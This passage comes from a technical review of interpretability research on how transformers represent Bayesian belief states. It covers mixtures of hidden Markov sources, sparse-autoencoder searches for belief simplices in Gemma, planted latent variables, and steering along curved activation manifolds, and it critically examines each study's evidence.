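where η_c is the belief the observer would hold if component c were certainly the source. Its entries sum to 1, so those of the block w_c η_c sum to w_c.

When token x arrives, the usual rule multiplies η by T^(x). Because of the zeros, each block is multiplied only by its own operator, which gives w_c η_c T_c^(x). Write p_c = η_c T_c^(x) 1 for the probability that component c gave to the token. Dividing by the total, Σ_k w_k p_k, gives a new list of the same form, with

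η_c' = η_c T_c^(x) / p_c

w_c' = w_c p_c / Σ_k w_k p_k

Each component's belief follows the ordinary update rule, regardless of the others. The components affect one another only through their weights, which shift towards the components that gave the token a higher probability.

Take two Mess3 sources with equal prior weights. Let the first have x = 0.05 and α = 0.85, and the second x = 0.15 and α = 0.6, so that the first changes state less often and its tokens are more reliable signs of its state. If the first token is A, the weights stay equal because both sources gave it a probability of 1/3. The beliefs become (0.85, 0.075, 0.075) and (0.6, 0.2, 0.2). If another A follows, the first source gave it a probability of 0.67 and the second 0.39, so the weight on the first rises to 0.63. The full belief is then

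η = (0.616, 0.008, 0.008, 0.270, 0.049, 0.049)

If the second token is B instead, the weight on the first source falls to 0.35. A single token can't identify the source, since both sources use the same three tokens equally often, but a repeated token is evidence for the first source and a change of token is evidence for the second.

The scaling determines the shape of the belief geometry. The first source's block can be plotted as a point in three-dimensional space. When w_1 is 1, the point lies on the Mess3 fractal in its usual triangle. When w_1 is 0.5, it lies on a half-sized copy halfway to the origin, and as w_1 approaches 0, the copy shrinks to a point. Together these copies form a cone (strictly a pyramid, since its base is a triangle) with its tip at the origin. The second source has its own cone. Because the weights sum to 1, one block can grow only as the other shrinks, so when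 the observer's belief is at the base of one cone, it is at the tip of the other. Ray and colleagues call this geometry telescoping.

### Two Mess3 sources in one transformer

To test the prediction, Ray and colleagues trained four-layer transformers on an equal mixture of two Mess3 sources with different parameters and a shared alphabet. Each sequence had a start marker followed by 127 tokens from a single source. They then fitted a linear probe to predict the six entries of the ideal belief from the residual stream after the third layer. On held-out contexts, R² was about 0.985, and the probe's outputs formed the two predicted cones. In an untrained network, R² was still about 0.45, probably because the belief depends heavily on the last few tokens and even random attention passes on some information about them.

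This experiment answers the objection that the probe in the 2024 result for a single Mess3 source may have recovered only the next-token distribution, since in that case the belief and the distribution are linear transformations of each other. Here the belief has six entries that sum to 1, so it varies in five dimensions, while a distribution over three tokens varies in only two. Different beliefs can therefore share a next-token prediction, as in RRXOR, and a linear probe that recovers all five dimensions must use more information than that prediction contains. For RRXOR the probe needed all layers joined together, whereas here one layer was enough.

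The overall R² can still be high when the fit is poor in some directions. The beliefs about the two sources mostly move together because an A favours the first state in both. A probe could therefore score well while missing some of the difference between them. Fitting the same probe to the true next-token probabilities would show how much of the 0.985 those two dimensions account for.

PCA gives some support that doesn't depend on a probe. When Ray and colleagues kept only the contexts in which the source was nearly certain, fewer directions explained most of the variance in the final layer's activations, as expected if the block for the unlikely source shrinks toward zero.

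The low-dimensional geometry appeared most clearly when the network's initial weights were small (random values with a standard deviation of 0.02). Ray and colleagues suggest that small weights put the network in the "rich" regime, in which training substantially changes its internal features. Large initial weights favour the "lazy" regime, in which a network can fit the data while its features stay close to their random starting point. The geometry therefore seems to depend on the initial weights as well as on the data and the loss.

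### Other ways to store the same belief

Ray and colleagues point out that other encodings could hold the same information in the same number of dimensions. For example, a network could store η_1 and η_2 at full size and keep the weights separately. For two Mess3 sources, that takes two dimensions for each belief and one for the weights, which again makes five. But this encoding would have no natural cones. The cones follow from assuming that the representation updates linearly apart from the final division, and that the next-token probabilities are a linear function of the representation. The transformer architecture guarantees neither assumption, because its output stage is linear in the logarithms of the probabilities.

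A linear probe can help distinguish the two encodings, because w_c η_c is a product and no linear map can compute it exactly from w_c and η_c stored separately. The high R² therefore favours the cones, although a linear map might still approximate the product well. Fitting a second probe to the unscaled beliefs η_c would be a useful comparison. This probe should do badly on an unlikely source if the network uses cones, and equally well at every weight if the network stores the beliefs separately.

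The difference could affect behaviour. If the weight on a source falls to 0.001, its block is tiny, and small errors in the activations could obscure the belief it encodes. If later text then made that source likely again, the network might have to recompute the source's state from the earlier tokens.

Yan, Yang and Zhong (2026), in *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers*, describe a related geometry for simpler sources. They define a source's "task vector" θ_c as the average activation on long sequences from that source, minus the average over all sources. In small transformers trained on biased dice or Markov chains, the activations of some middle layers were approximately

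h ≈ average + Σ_c w_c θ_c + (a vector for the latest token)

Once the source and the latest token are known, nothing else in the context helps predict these sequences, so each η_c adds no further information and only the weights remain. The formula failed when Yan and colleagues hid strings of balanced brackets among random tokens, where the next token also depends on much earlier brackets. Mess3 sources have hidden states that the latest token doesn't reveal, so they too need a whole block for each source rather than just a weight.

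Yan and colleagues also found that one network can both memorise and generalise. On sequences from new sources, the activations moved into a separate subspace nearly perpendicular to the task vectors. This happened only when the training data contained enough different sources.

### Few active sources, several dimensions in each

At the start of a document, many sources have significant weight, so many blocks are active. As evidence accumulates, one source's weight approaches 1 and the blocks for the other sources shrink towards zero. Ray and colleagues call the resulting features "eventually sparse". With 1,000 sources of three states each, the belief can vary in 2,999 dimensions, but once the source is certain, it varies in only two.

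A sparse autoencoder's (SAE's) features are also sparse, but each is a single direction. In Ray and colleagues' account, the natural unit is a subspace with several dimensions, and each source has its own. This subspace is nearly empty in most contexts and contains a whole belief geometry when its source is active. An SAE might therefore split one source's fractal into pieces, as it might split Bloch Walk's disk.

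The activity becomes sparse more quickly when the sources differ more. Cagnetta and Christensen's logarithm applies to topics drawn at random, which differ greatly. Two writers with similar styles may be more like the coins with biases of 0.50 and 0.51, and both would then keep noticeable weight throughout a long document. Ray and colleagues regard the overlap between real sources as an important open question.

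With a continuous range of sources, the picture would need infinitely many cones. But for a coin whose bias can be anything between 0 and 1, an observer needs only the numbers of heads and tails. A network would do better to keep those two counts, or recompute them from the context, than to store a weight for every possible coin.

Sources can also fall into families, so the observer has to infer both the family and the source within it. *Learning Source Structure* (2026) reports that transformers trained on several families at once closely matched the Bayesian predictor that makes both inferences.

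### Factored beliefs within each source

Each source may itself have several parts. Suppose there are four sources, and each consists of three parts with three states. If a source's operators meet the condition for factoring, the observer can replace its joint belief over 27 combinations with three small beliefs. The savings are as follows:

| Dimensions | Joint belief in each source | Factored belief in each source |
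|---|---|---|
| Beliefs within one source | 26 | 6 |
| Beliefs within all four sources | 104 | 24 |
| Component weights | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 107 | 27 |

These numbers come from arithmetic, not an experiment. Ray and colleagues expect networks trained on such data to find the parts and give each one its own subspace while also tracking the component weights, but their experiment used two sources without separate parts.

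The factored form makes prediction harder. With joint beliefs, the probability of a token is a linear function of the blocks. With factored ones, the network has to multiply the probabilities from the three parts of each source and then average the products using the weights:

P(x) = Σ_c w_c Π_n (η_(c,n) T_(c,n)^(x) 1)

Here η_(c,n) is the belief about part n of source c.

Sources that share parts would take fewer dimensions to represent. Two novelists, for example, may differ in plot and tone but follow the same grammar. If one of the three parts behaved identically in all four sources and affected the tokens in the same way, the observer's belief about it would be the same whichever source was active. One copy of that belief would then be enough, and the total would fall from 27 dimensions to 21.

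## Searching for belief states in models of natural text

In the experiments so far, researchers fitted their probes to ideal beliefs calculated from processes they had written themselves. For English, nobody knows the operators or even what the latent states are, so researchers can't calculate ideal beliefs to fit a probe to.

In 2026, two researchers tried different ways around this problem. One searched inside an ordinary language model, without using labels, for the shape that belief states would form. The other hid a known latent variable in otherwise ordinary text and trained a new model on that text.

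### A search without labels

If a network stores a belief over three latent states linearly, its activations should contain a flat triangle, with the least ambiguous contexts nearest the corners. Levinson (2026), in *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders*, searched for such shapes in layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B, an open model from Google with 9 billion parameters. The search has four steps:

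1. Start from a published SAE with 16,384 directions, of which about 68 are active on a typical token. Sort the directions into 512 groups (768 in a second run), so that those in each group lie close to a shared low-dimensional subspace.
2. For each token in a sample of web text, add up the contributions of one group's directions and ignore the rest.
3. Fit a simplex to the resulting points. A small neural network approximates each point as a mixture of K extreme points, the corners, and gives it K mixture weights that sum to 1. Keep the groups for which the fit stops improving sharply at three or more corners.
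4. Test whether the position in the simplex matters for the model's predictions.

Levinson selected 13 groups for the last step, 11 with three corners and two with four. They contain between 4 and 26 directions each.

He first checked the method on a small transformer trained on a five-part process like the one Shai and colleagues used, with three Mess3 parts and two Bloch Walks. Each part matched a different group of SAE directions. Linear regressions from each group to the true belief about its part had a mean R² of 0.61 on held-out data, ranging from 0.31 for one Mess3 part to 0.89 for another. These figures come from the best of many settings, and for Gemma there are no true beliefs to compare the settings against. The parts also overlapped in this network, whereas Shai and colleagues had found nearly perpendicular subspaces. The plane that best displayed one part usually also separated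 the sub-tokens of another.

### The tiling artefact

A triangle can appear even when the model has no belief state over three possibilities. For example, if one SAE direction is active on legal text, another on recipes and a third on computer code, and no two are ever active together, the points lie along three spokes. A triangle fits the ends of the spokes well, although the model never divides its probability among three possibilities. Levinson calls this a tiling artefact because the directions cover separate regions, as tiles do.

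His test compares two ways of predicting the model's output. He takes the 50 tokens whose log-probabilities vary most and predicts each from the mixture weights by linear regression. He then predicts each from whichever single direction in the group works best for that token. If the mixture weights consistently predict better, they contain information that no single direction has. He ran the test both on contexts near the corners and on contexts in the interior, where a real mixture should matter most.

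For comparison, Levinson shuffled the SAE's directions into random groups of the same sizes. Three of these null groups passed the geometric screening. None of them passed the prediction test, whereas five of the 13 real groups passed at least one version:

| Group | Directions | Tokens won by the mixture weights, near corners | Tokens won, interior |
|---|---|---|---|
| 512_181 | 26 | 100% | 100% |
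| 512_229 | 22 | 100% | 58% |
| 768_596 | 6 | 98% | 16% |
| 512_471 | 10 | 0% | 84% |
| 512_504 | 22 | 0% | 100% |
| Best null group | 17 | 22% | 0% |

The margins are moderate. For group 512_181, the mean R² near the corners is 0.61 with the mixture weights and 0.54 with the best single direction.

Some of the p-values are below 10^−14, but they compare tokens within one group, so they are little evidence that real groups differ from random ones. The evidence for that difference is that five of the 13 real groups passed and none of the three null groups did. If real and null groups were equally likely to pass, all five passes would fall in real groups 29% of the time. The caption to Levinson's table of results says that one null group passed the interior test, but the table and the text contradict this. If the caption were right, the pass rates would be almost equal.

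The test also doesn't rule out tiling as fully as Levinson suggests. With the three directions for law, recipes and code, suppose the three kinds of text are equally common and a token's log-probability is −1 in law, −2 in recipes and −3 in code. The best single direction then explains 75% of the variance in log-probability. The mixture weights explain 100% because they identify all three kinds, even though no context is ever a mixture. A regression on all the directions in the group would be a fairer comparison.

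Group 768_596 looks much like this example. At each of its three corners, a single direction supplies at least 97% of the group's activity. Levinson had a language model describe the corners, and its descriptions were third-person, first-person and second-person text. The published automatic labels for the three dominant directions are instead programming terms, charitable donations and conversational phrases.

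Levinson also steered the model from one corner towards another and had a second language model judge whether the continuation fitted the target corner's description. The eight real groups whose descriptions were reliable enough for this test scored between 0.12 and 0.42, and the null groups scored between 0.15 and 0.36. Only 768_596 scored higher than the best null group. Levinson emphasises that this is the only group to do well on both prediction and steering, but it was also the only one of the five that qualified for the steering test. The judge recognised 768_596's second-person corner in 7% of unsteered texts.

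Levinson calls the findings preliminary and notes that they cover one layer of one model. Simplex, the organisation behind the theory, supported the work with a scholarship and computing resources.

### What a sparse autoencoder does to a shape

Levinson's search can find only the shapes that the SAE leaves recognisable. Ray and colleagues predict multi-dimensional subspaces, which an SAE may split into single directions.

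Two directions are enough to describe every point on a plane, as long as both can be active at once. If only one can be active at a time, coming within 10% of the radius of every point on a circle takes 16 lines through the centre, and coming within 5% takes 32. Dalili and Mahdavi (2026), in *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability*, prove a general version. If a feature of size t fills d dimensions and at most k directions can be active, with k less than d, the number of directions needed for an error of ε is at least

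C (t/ε)^((d−k)/k)

for some positive constant C.

Even when enough directions can be active, an SAE that penalises the sum of their activations can lower its penalty by adding more directions. A point of length 1 halfway between two perpendicular directions has a penalty of 0.71 + 0.71 ≈ 1.41, but only 1 if a direction points straight at it. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, trained SAEs on points from a circle, and the loss kept falling as they added dozens of directions. When the points also varied in their distance from the centre, the loss levelled off early. The cones that Ray and colleagues predict vary in this way too, so they may be less prone to splitting, but experiments on toy shapes alone can't show whether they are.

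Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, tested SAEs on shapes in a real language model, Llama-3.1-8B. They varied one thing at a time in a template sentence and found that days of the week lie on a circle, years on a helix and temperatures along a line. Moving the activations along these shapes changed the model's predictions smoothly. They then trained SAEs of five designs on the same layer and distinguished three possible outcomes:

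- Capture: a small, fixed set of directions spans the whole shape.
- Shattering: each region of the shape has its own directions, with almost no overlap.
- Dilution: many partly redundant directions cover overlapping regions.

The SAEs diluted the shapes, meaning that reconstructing one took far more directions than it has dimensions. In the shape for calendar years, some directions were active once every ten years and others tracked the decade. *Can SAEs Capture Neural Geometry?*, an account of the work by Goodfire, the company where it took place, gives the example of temperature, where a direction for cold weather is active at one end of the line and one for extreme heat at the other.

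Tiling by an SAE is therefore not evidence against a belief state. In Levinson's toy network, where the true beliefs are known, different SAE directions were active in different regions of the same Mess3 triangle. A group of directions can tile either a real belief geometry or several unrelated topics that happen to fit a triangle.

The results of Bhalla and colleagues also raise a doubt about Levinson's first step. They used three known shapes to compare ways of working out which directions belong to the same shape. Statistics on which directions are active together separated the shapes well, but the similarity of the directions did not. Engels, Michaud and colleagues had used that similarity to find multi-dimensional features in GPT-2 and Mistral 7B. Levinson's algorithm looks for shared subspaces rather than similar pairs, so it may do better, but it too ignores which directions are active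 together.

Newer methods learn blocks of directions from the start, limiting how many blocks can be active but letting the position within each block vary freely. Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *Structuring Sparsity*, mixed known shapes and recovered each with an R² of 0.93 to 0.97, compared with about 0.53 for a standard SAE. Their tests on trained networks used vision models. In the language model Mistral-7B, Dalili and Mahdavi found the full ring of months inside a single block, while a standard SAE spread its main contributions over 12 directions. *A Deeper Analysis of Block-Sparse Featurizers* (2026) reports that some splitting remains. Such blocks would be a better starting point for a search like Levinson's, but they would still be unlabeled.

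### Planting a known variable

Jerpelea (2026), in *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text*, restored the labels by controlling how the text was written. The language model Gemma-2-2B, called the teacher, writes the text while a program steers it at every token along one of eight SAE directions. These directions were chosen to be unrelated to one another and hard to spot in the text. The latent state is the direction in use, and the eight states form a ring. At each token, the process stays in its current state with probability 0.95 or moves to each of its two neighbours with probability 0.025, so it spends about 20 tokens in a state.

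The program recomputes the teacher's activations for the earlier text without steering at every step. The next token therefore depends only on the visible text and the current state, which gives the operator

T^(x)_ij = P(move from i to j) × P(teacher writes x | text so far, state j)

This operator changes with the text, unlike an ordinary HMM's, but the usual update rule still applies. An ideal observer who can run the teacher in all eight states can calculate the exact belief at every token.

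Jerpelea trained a 110-million-parameter student from scratch on 400,000 of these documents, each 256 tokens long. The student saw only the text. One control student learned from text with no steering. Another learned from text with the same eight states and the same probability of staying, but in which the process could jump to any other state with equal probability. Jerpelea then fitted linear probes to the ideal beliefs on new documents from the ring process:

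| | R² of the probe | Most probable state is correct |
|---|---|---|
| Student trained on the ring | 0.49 | 58% |
| Control with the same states but no ring | 0.41 | 52% |
| Ideal observer | – | 76% |

We shouldn't expect the student to match the observer, because it doesn't have access to the teacher's probabilities and has to separate the planted variable from everything else in the text. Even so, an R² of 0.49 is well below the values near 1 for Mess3 and Bloch Walk.

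Most of that score doesn't depend on the ring. A network that has learned what each kind of steering does to the text can often recognise the current state from the last couple of dozen tokens, whatever order the states come in. The control also had a latent variable to track and may hold beliefs suited to its own process, so its 0.41 isn't evidence against belief states. But only the 0.08 gap between the student's 0.49 and the control's 0.41 bears on whether the student updates its belief by the ring's rule.

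Knowing the ring should help an observer most just after a switch. An observer who knows the ring gives each neighbour a prior probability of 0.025, while an observer who expects jumps to any state gives it only 0.007. This difference is equivalent to about 1.25 nats of evidence. Jerpelea estimates that each token provides 0.05 to 0.1 nats, so the observer who knows the ring needs to read roughly 12 to 25 fewer tokens.

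To check where the gap comes from, Jerpelea scored the probes only on each document's first dwell, the stretch before the state first changes. Knowing the ring barely helps there because there is no earlier state to reason from. The student and the control did equally well, which suggests that the gap reflects learned transitions rather than a generally better student. But Jerpelea trained only one student of each kind, so it is unknown how much the gap would vary between training runs. Comparing the true belief with that of an ideal observer who assumes random jumps would also show how large a gap to expect.

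### Belief geometry and concept geometry

Jerpelea also examined how the student arranges the eight states themselves. This is concept geometry, the arrangement of the values a variable can take, such as the circle of weekdays. It differs from belief geometry, which is an arrangement of beliefs, such as the Mess3 fractal. To measure the concept geometry, Jerpelea averaged the student's activations over all tokens written in each state, which gives one point per state.

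PCA showed these points in the exact order of the ring. But just after a switch, for example from state 2 to state 3, the activations may still reflect state 2. Each average then includes traces of the neighbouring states, which is enough to produce a ring. When Jerpelea used only the first dwell, the ring disappeared from the two leading PCA directions.

A weaker ring remained in other directions. Jerpelea looked for vectors u and v such that the average activation μ_i for state i satisfies

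μ_i ≈ u cos(2πi/8) + v sin(2πi/8)

apart from a constant offset. The best fit in layer 11 explained 38% of the variance among the eight points. There are 2,520 ways to arrange eight states on a ring, and the true order gave the best fit of them all. In both controls it ranked near the middle.

The ranking is strong evidence that the order is not an accident, but the effect is modest. Averaged over all orders, the fit explains two-sevenths (29%) of the variance for any eight points. Jerpelea suggests that the ring is faint because the planted variable accounts for little of what the student has to represent.

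The first dwell also doesn't fully separate the two geometries. An observer who is sure of state 2 must allow for a move to state 1 or 3 at the next token, but not to state 6. The average belief during state 2 therefore gives states 1 and 3 more probability than more distant states, even if no switch has happened. If the activations are linear in the belief, the eight averages will form a faint ring, even if the student stores the states in eight unrelated directions. Using only tokens at which the ideal observer is nearly certain would reduce this effect.

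Jerpelea acknowledges that the evidence is correlational, because the experiments didn't change the student's activations. The experiments show that a transformer picks up a Markov variable when someone has put one into the text, but not whether English already contains similar variables.

### A known process in the prompt

Another way to get ground truth in a model of natural text is to put a known process in the prompt without changing the model's training, as other researchers have done with numbers drawn from known distributions. Dai, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs*, gave 12 open language models sequences from 75 HMMs with four latent states each. The models had to infer both the operators and the current state from the prompt. As the sequences grew towards 4,096 tokens, the models' predictions generally approached those of an ideal observer who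 knows the operators.

The models predicted well, but this didn't show how they made their predictions. Dai and colleagues compared the outputs with those of several known algorithms. One estimates the operators from counts of short token sequences and then updates a belief, while others predict from the last few tokens. No single algorithm matched the models on every HMM. The researchers also found low-dimensional representations inside the models, and altering these changed the predictions. Earlier layers contained information that a probe could read but that the later computation didn't use.

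## Beliefs about numbers and stories in pretrained models, and attempts to change them

A list of random numbers is an even simpler process to put in a prompt than an HMM. In *The Shape of Beliefs*, Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026) gave the small pretrained model Llama-3.2-1B long comma-separated lists of whole numbers drawn from a normal distribution (a bell curve). A reader has to infer two hidden quantities, the distribution's mean and its standard deviation, or spread. The model has a single token for each whole number from 0 to 999, so its prediction after each comma can be compared directly with the true distribution.

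### Curves in the activations

The model starts by giving all the numbers similar probabilities, but after about 100 numbers its prediction closely matches the source. A hundred numbers are too few to show a smooth bell curve, so Sarfati and colleagues conclude that the model's prior favours normal distributions.

A good match doesn't prove that the model has inferred a mean and a spread. *Density estimation with LLMs* (2024) found that Llama models behave roughly as if they placed a small bump on every number seen so far and added up the bumps. With 100 numbers and a standard bump width, this method also gives a smooth curve, with a spread only about 8% too large.

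The activations vary smoothly with both the mean and the spread. Sarfati and colleagues saved the activations at the commas and applied PCA. When the mean ranged from 300 to 700 with a fixed spread of 100, the activations formed a smooth, strongly curved path. When the spread ranged from 20 to 200 with a fixed mean of 500, they formed another curve, roughly perpendicular to the first. Models from the Llama, LFM and OLMo families have similar curves.

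A linear probe distinguished nine means (300, 350, ..., 700) with an accuracy of 0.87 at the first layer and 0.99 at the last, where guessing would give 0.11. The average of 100 numbers is typically within 10 of the true mean, so an observer who averaged them would be right about 99% of the time. A probe trained to separate 300 from 350 worked less well on pairs further along the range, which Sarfati and colleagues take as a sign of curvature. But this could also happen if the means lay on a straight line, because a boundary at 325 puts 650 and 700 on the same side, and the probe can't separate them without a new boundary.

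After several hundred numbers, an ideal observer is almost certain of the mean and the spread. The curves therefore connect nearly certain beliefs, like a path from corner to corner of a simplex. In Jerpelea's terms, they are closer to concept geometry than to belief geometry. Seeing how the model represents uncertainty requires a list of numbers that makes it uncertain again.

### When the source changes

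Sarfati and colleagues gave the model 1,000 numbers from a source with a mean of 300 and a spread of 100, then changed the mean to 700 and kept the spread the same. The mean of the model's predictions quickly moved to 700, but their spread widened sharply and took about 300 tokens to return to 100.

The paper's appendix compares this with an ideal observer who assumes that all the numbers come from one unchanging normal distribution. After n new numbers, this observer's mean is the average of the whole list. Its spread also includes the distance between the two groups:

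mean = (300 × 1000 + 700n) / (1000 + n)

spread = √(100² + 400² × 1000n / (1000 + n)²)

| Numbers since the switch | Observer's mean | Observer's spread |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 300 | 100 |
| 10 | 304 | 108 |
| 100 | 336 | 152 |
| 300 | 392 | 196 |
| 1,000 | 500 | 224 |

The model adapts much faster than this, but the observer is ideal only for a source that never changes. A fairer comparison would use an observer that allows for a switch, such as the one described in *Bayesian Online Changepoint Detection* (2007), which keeps a probability distribution over how long ago the last change happened.

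Suppose such an observer knows that the spread is always 100, gives each step a 1 in 1,000 chance of a switch, and thinks the new mean could be anywhere in the range. If the first two numbers after the switch are both near 700, it is more than 99% sure that the source has changed. After ten numbers, its predicted spread is back to about 105. An observer who also had to relearn the spread would need more numbers, but after 50 it would typically estimate the spread to within about 10%. The model narrows its predictions slowly compared with these observers.

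Transformers can learn to make this kind of inference. Dudley, Bi and colleagues (*In-Context Learning Under Regime Change*, 2026) trained small transformers on sequences of 30 examples in which a linear rule changed at an unknown point. The networks' errors closely tracked those of a Bayesian observer who averages over all possible change points.

Llama may be doing something simpler, such as gradually forgetting old evidence. In *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian*, Gupta, Corona and colleagues (2025) switched a coin's probability of heads from 0.75 to 0.25 after 50 flips. The language models' predictions didn't match those of an observer who counted all the flips equally. Some models' predictions were matched almost perfectly by an observer who multiplied the old counts by a constant slightly below 1 before adding each new flip.

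Forgetting at a single rate would also explain why the mean settles before the spread. If old numbers still carry a share q of the total weight, the predicted mean is 700 − 400q and the spread is √(100² + 400²q(1 − q)). When q is 0.05, the mean is 680, close to its final value of 700, but the spread is still 133, well above its final value of 100.

A fixed rate of forgetting doesn't explain how the model responds to repeated switches between sources. Sarfati and colleagues alternated between the two means in ten blocks of 1,000 numbers. The model adapted faster at later switches, and its activations moved more directly between the regions for the two sources. They call this early evidence that the model learns the pattern of switching. An observer who already knew both sources would only have to infer which one was active, and a single number typically changes the odds between them by a factor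 of about 3,000. Unlike the component weights of a non-ergodic process, this observer's belief could never settle permanently, because the source keeps switching.

### Steering in a straight line and along the curve

Sarfati and colleagues also tried to change the model's belief directly. They took the average last-layer activations for lists with means of 300 and 700, and added half the difference to activations from lists with a mean of 300. The mean of the predictions moved to 500 as intended, but the spread became far too large. They then fitted a smooth curve through the average activations for the intermediate means and moved the activations along that curve instead. This brought the mean to 500 and kept the spread much closer to 100. Steering along the difference between two probe directions also made the spread far too large. Combining the probes for all nine means worked better,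 but only between 300 and 500.

Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, found the same contrast in Llama-3.1-8B with questions such as "What day is four days after Monday?". The average activations for the seven answers form a loop. When the researchers moved the activations along the loop, the model's answer passed through the days in order. When they moved the activations in a straight line, the probability jumped from the first day to the last, skipping the days between. Near the midpoint, unrelated tokens sometimes became more probable than any single day. Across weekdays, months, letters and ages, the curved paths kept the outputs on average 2.8 times closer to the model's normal ones than the straight paths did.

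### How a linear encoding produces a curve

These results seem to contradict the earlier findings that networks encode beliefs linearly. But a linear encoding of probabilities also produces a curved path when a distribution over many outcomes moves along. Suppose there are only five numbers:

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean of 2 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
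| Mean of 3 | 0 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Mean of 4 | 0 | 0 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 0.5 |
| Halfway between means of 2 and 4 | 1/8 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/8 | 1.5 |

The last row has the right mean, 3, but it is three times as variable as the correct distribution for that mean. The correct distribution is therefore not on the straight line between the distributions for 2 and 4, so the path from 2 to 4 has to bend. If the activations are a linear function of these probabilities, and no two distributions share an activation, the path of the activations bends too.

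Shai and colleagues note that predictive vectors overlap when their contexts imply similar futures. With a spread of 100, distributions with means of 300 and 500 share about a third of their probability, and those with means of 300 and 700 share about 5%. The path from 300 to 700 therefore bends a lot.

The halfway point also represents a belief, that of an observer who thinks either of two sources is equally likely to be active. For sources with means of 300 and 700, that observer's prediction has a mean of 500 and a spread of 224, with one hump around each source's mean. On this account, the straight push produces the belief "either 300 or 700", while the researchers wanted "500".

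This accounts for several of the observations:

- The paths are curved, although linear probes can read the mean.
- Straight steering gives too wide a distribution, and probability jumps between days that aren't neighbours.
- Sarfati and colleagues couldn't predict the activations for a new combination of mean and spread by adding the separate effects of each. Narrowing a distribution centred on 500 adds probability near 500, which is the wrong change for a distribution centred on 300.

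It also affects how to interpret the comparison by Wurgaft and colleagues. They measure how natural an output is by its distance from a curve fitted to the model's ordinary answers, nearly all of which strongly favour one day. An output that gives Monday and Thursday equal probability would score as unnatural, although it is the right belief for a reader who knows only that the answer is one of those two days.

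The linear account doesn't explain why the straight push fails at the last layer, because the output stage is linear in the logarithms of the probabilities. *The Information Geometry of Softmax* (Park, Nief and colleagues, 2026) shows that a straight line at this stage favours outcomes that are likely at both endpoints. Halfway between a context where the model predicts "Paris" and one where it predicts "Berlin", both names lose probability, and words that are plausible in both contexts, such as "the", gain it. This could be why unrelated tokens rose in the weekday experiment, since a simple mixture of the two endpoints can't explain that rise.

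Averaging the logarithms of two normal distributions with the same spread gives a normal distribution with that spread, centred halfway between them. If the model's distributions were exactly normal, the straight push should therefore have worked perfectly. It might have failed because they have heavier tails. In a normal distribution with a mean of 700 and a spread of 100, the log-probability of 300 is 8 nats below the peak. If the model's log-probabilities never fell more than 4 nats below the peak, then halfway between distributions centred on 300 and 700, the values 300, 500 and 700 would all be equally likely, and the distribution would be very wide.

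Curvature alone doesn't show how the model encodes its beliefs, because many non-linear encodings would also produce curves. A better test would use contexts that leave an ideal observer uncertain which of two known sources generated them. If the middle layers encode probabilities linearly, the activations for these contexts should lie on the straight line between the activations for certainty in each source.

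### Rating a story sentence by sentence

In *Stories in Space*, Bigelow, Sarfati and colleagues (2026) looked for beliefs that change as a model reads ordinary prose. They gave Llama-3.1-8B short computer-generated stories and, after each sentence, asked it to rate from 0 to 10 how happy, sad, angry, surprising, fearful or disgusting the story was. They also asked about six genres and six arbitrary concepts. Each score was the average of the possible ratings, weighted by the model's probability for each and divided by ten.

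The scores change as the plots would suggest. In one story, a boy named Samuel falls down a hole and discovers frightened creatures trapped in a cave. The happiness score drops when he falls, and the sadness score rises when he finds the creatures. Both changes reverse when he frees them.

Bigelow and colleagues then ran the model on the stories without asking for ratings. Linear probes on layer 9 predicted the scores with a typical error of 0.09 for emotions and genres and 0.11 for the arbitrary concepts, so the activations contain this information even when no rating is requested.

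To compare the model's behaviour with its activations, they took the highest-scoring sentences for each concept and averaged their positions in two low-dimensional maps, one of the scores and one of the activations. The distances between concepts in the two maps had a correlation of 0.92 for emotions, 0.89 for genres and 0.71 for the arbitrary concepts. The distances between emotions also closely matched human judgements of how pleasant and intense each emotion is.

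The correlation for arbitrary concepts shows how much agreement the method can produce even when the concepts don't form a meaningful set. Six concepts give only 15 distances, and these aren't independent. The researchers also chose the sentences for both maps by their scores. If the saddest sentences are often among the angriest too, sadness and anger will be close together in both maps.

Steering provides causal evidence, since adding the difference between average activations at a single layer changed the later ratings. Adding a probe's direction at one layer didn't change them, because later layers cancelled the change, but adding it across seven layers did. Steering towards sadness also raised the ratings for anger and lowered those for happiness. The distances between concepts helped to predict this spillover for emotions and genres, but not for the arbitrary concepts.

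### Is a sadness rating a belief?

Bigelow and colleagues define a belief state as a probability distribution over a space of concepts, given the story so far. Their scores show only the average of each distribution. A score of 0.5 could mean that the model assigns nearly all its probability to the story being moderately sad, or that it splits its probability evenly between ratings of 0 and 10. Even the full distribution over ratings would mainly show uncertainty about which number to give.

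In the strict sense, a belief is about a latent state that helps to determine the rest of the text. A rating of how sad a story has been so far isn't a belief in this sense, because it depends on sentences the reader has already seen. An ideal observer can't expect its belief about a fixed fact to rise or fall, because it would already have made any change it could foresee. A sadness rating can change predictably, since someone reading about the trapped creatures may call the story sad so far and still expect a happy ending.

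A rating could still be computed from a belief. If every latent state of the story had its own level of sadness, the expected sadness would be a weighted sum of the entries of η, and a linear probe could read it. That would fit the results, but so would a model that only tracks the emotional tone of the text. The style in which each story was generated, such as tragic or lighthearted, would be a better target because it stays the same throughout the story and researchers could check after each sentence whether the model's probabilities for it are accurate.

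### The same answer with different evidence behind it

A belief also determines how a prediction should respond to new evidence. If an observer starts out considering every bias of a coin equally likely, one head in two flips and 20 heads in 40 both give a probability of 0.5. After another head, the probability rises to 0.60 in the first case and only 0.51 in the second. Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Future*, use this to measure how many observations a model's prediction is worth. They give the model old evidence and then m new flips, and fit

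prediction = c + a × (old share of heads) + S × (new share of heads)

The worth of the old evidence is then m × a/S. For an ideal observer who has seen 64 flips, it is exactly 64.

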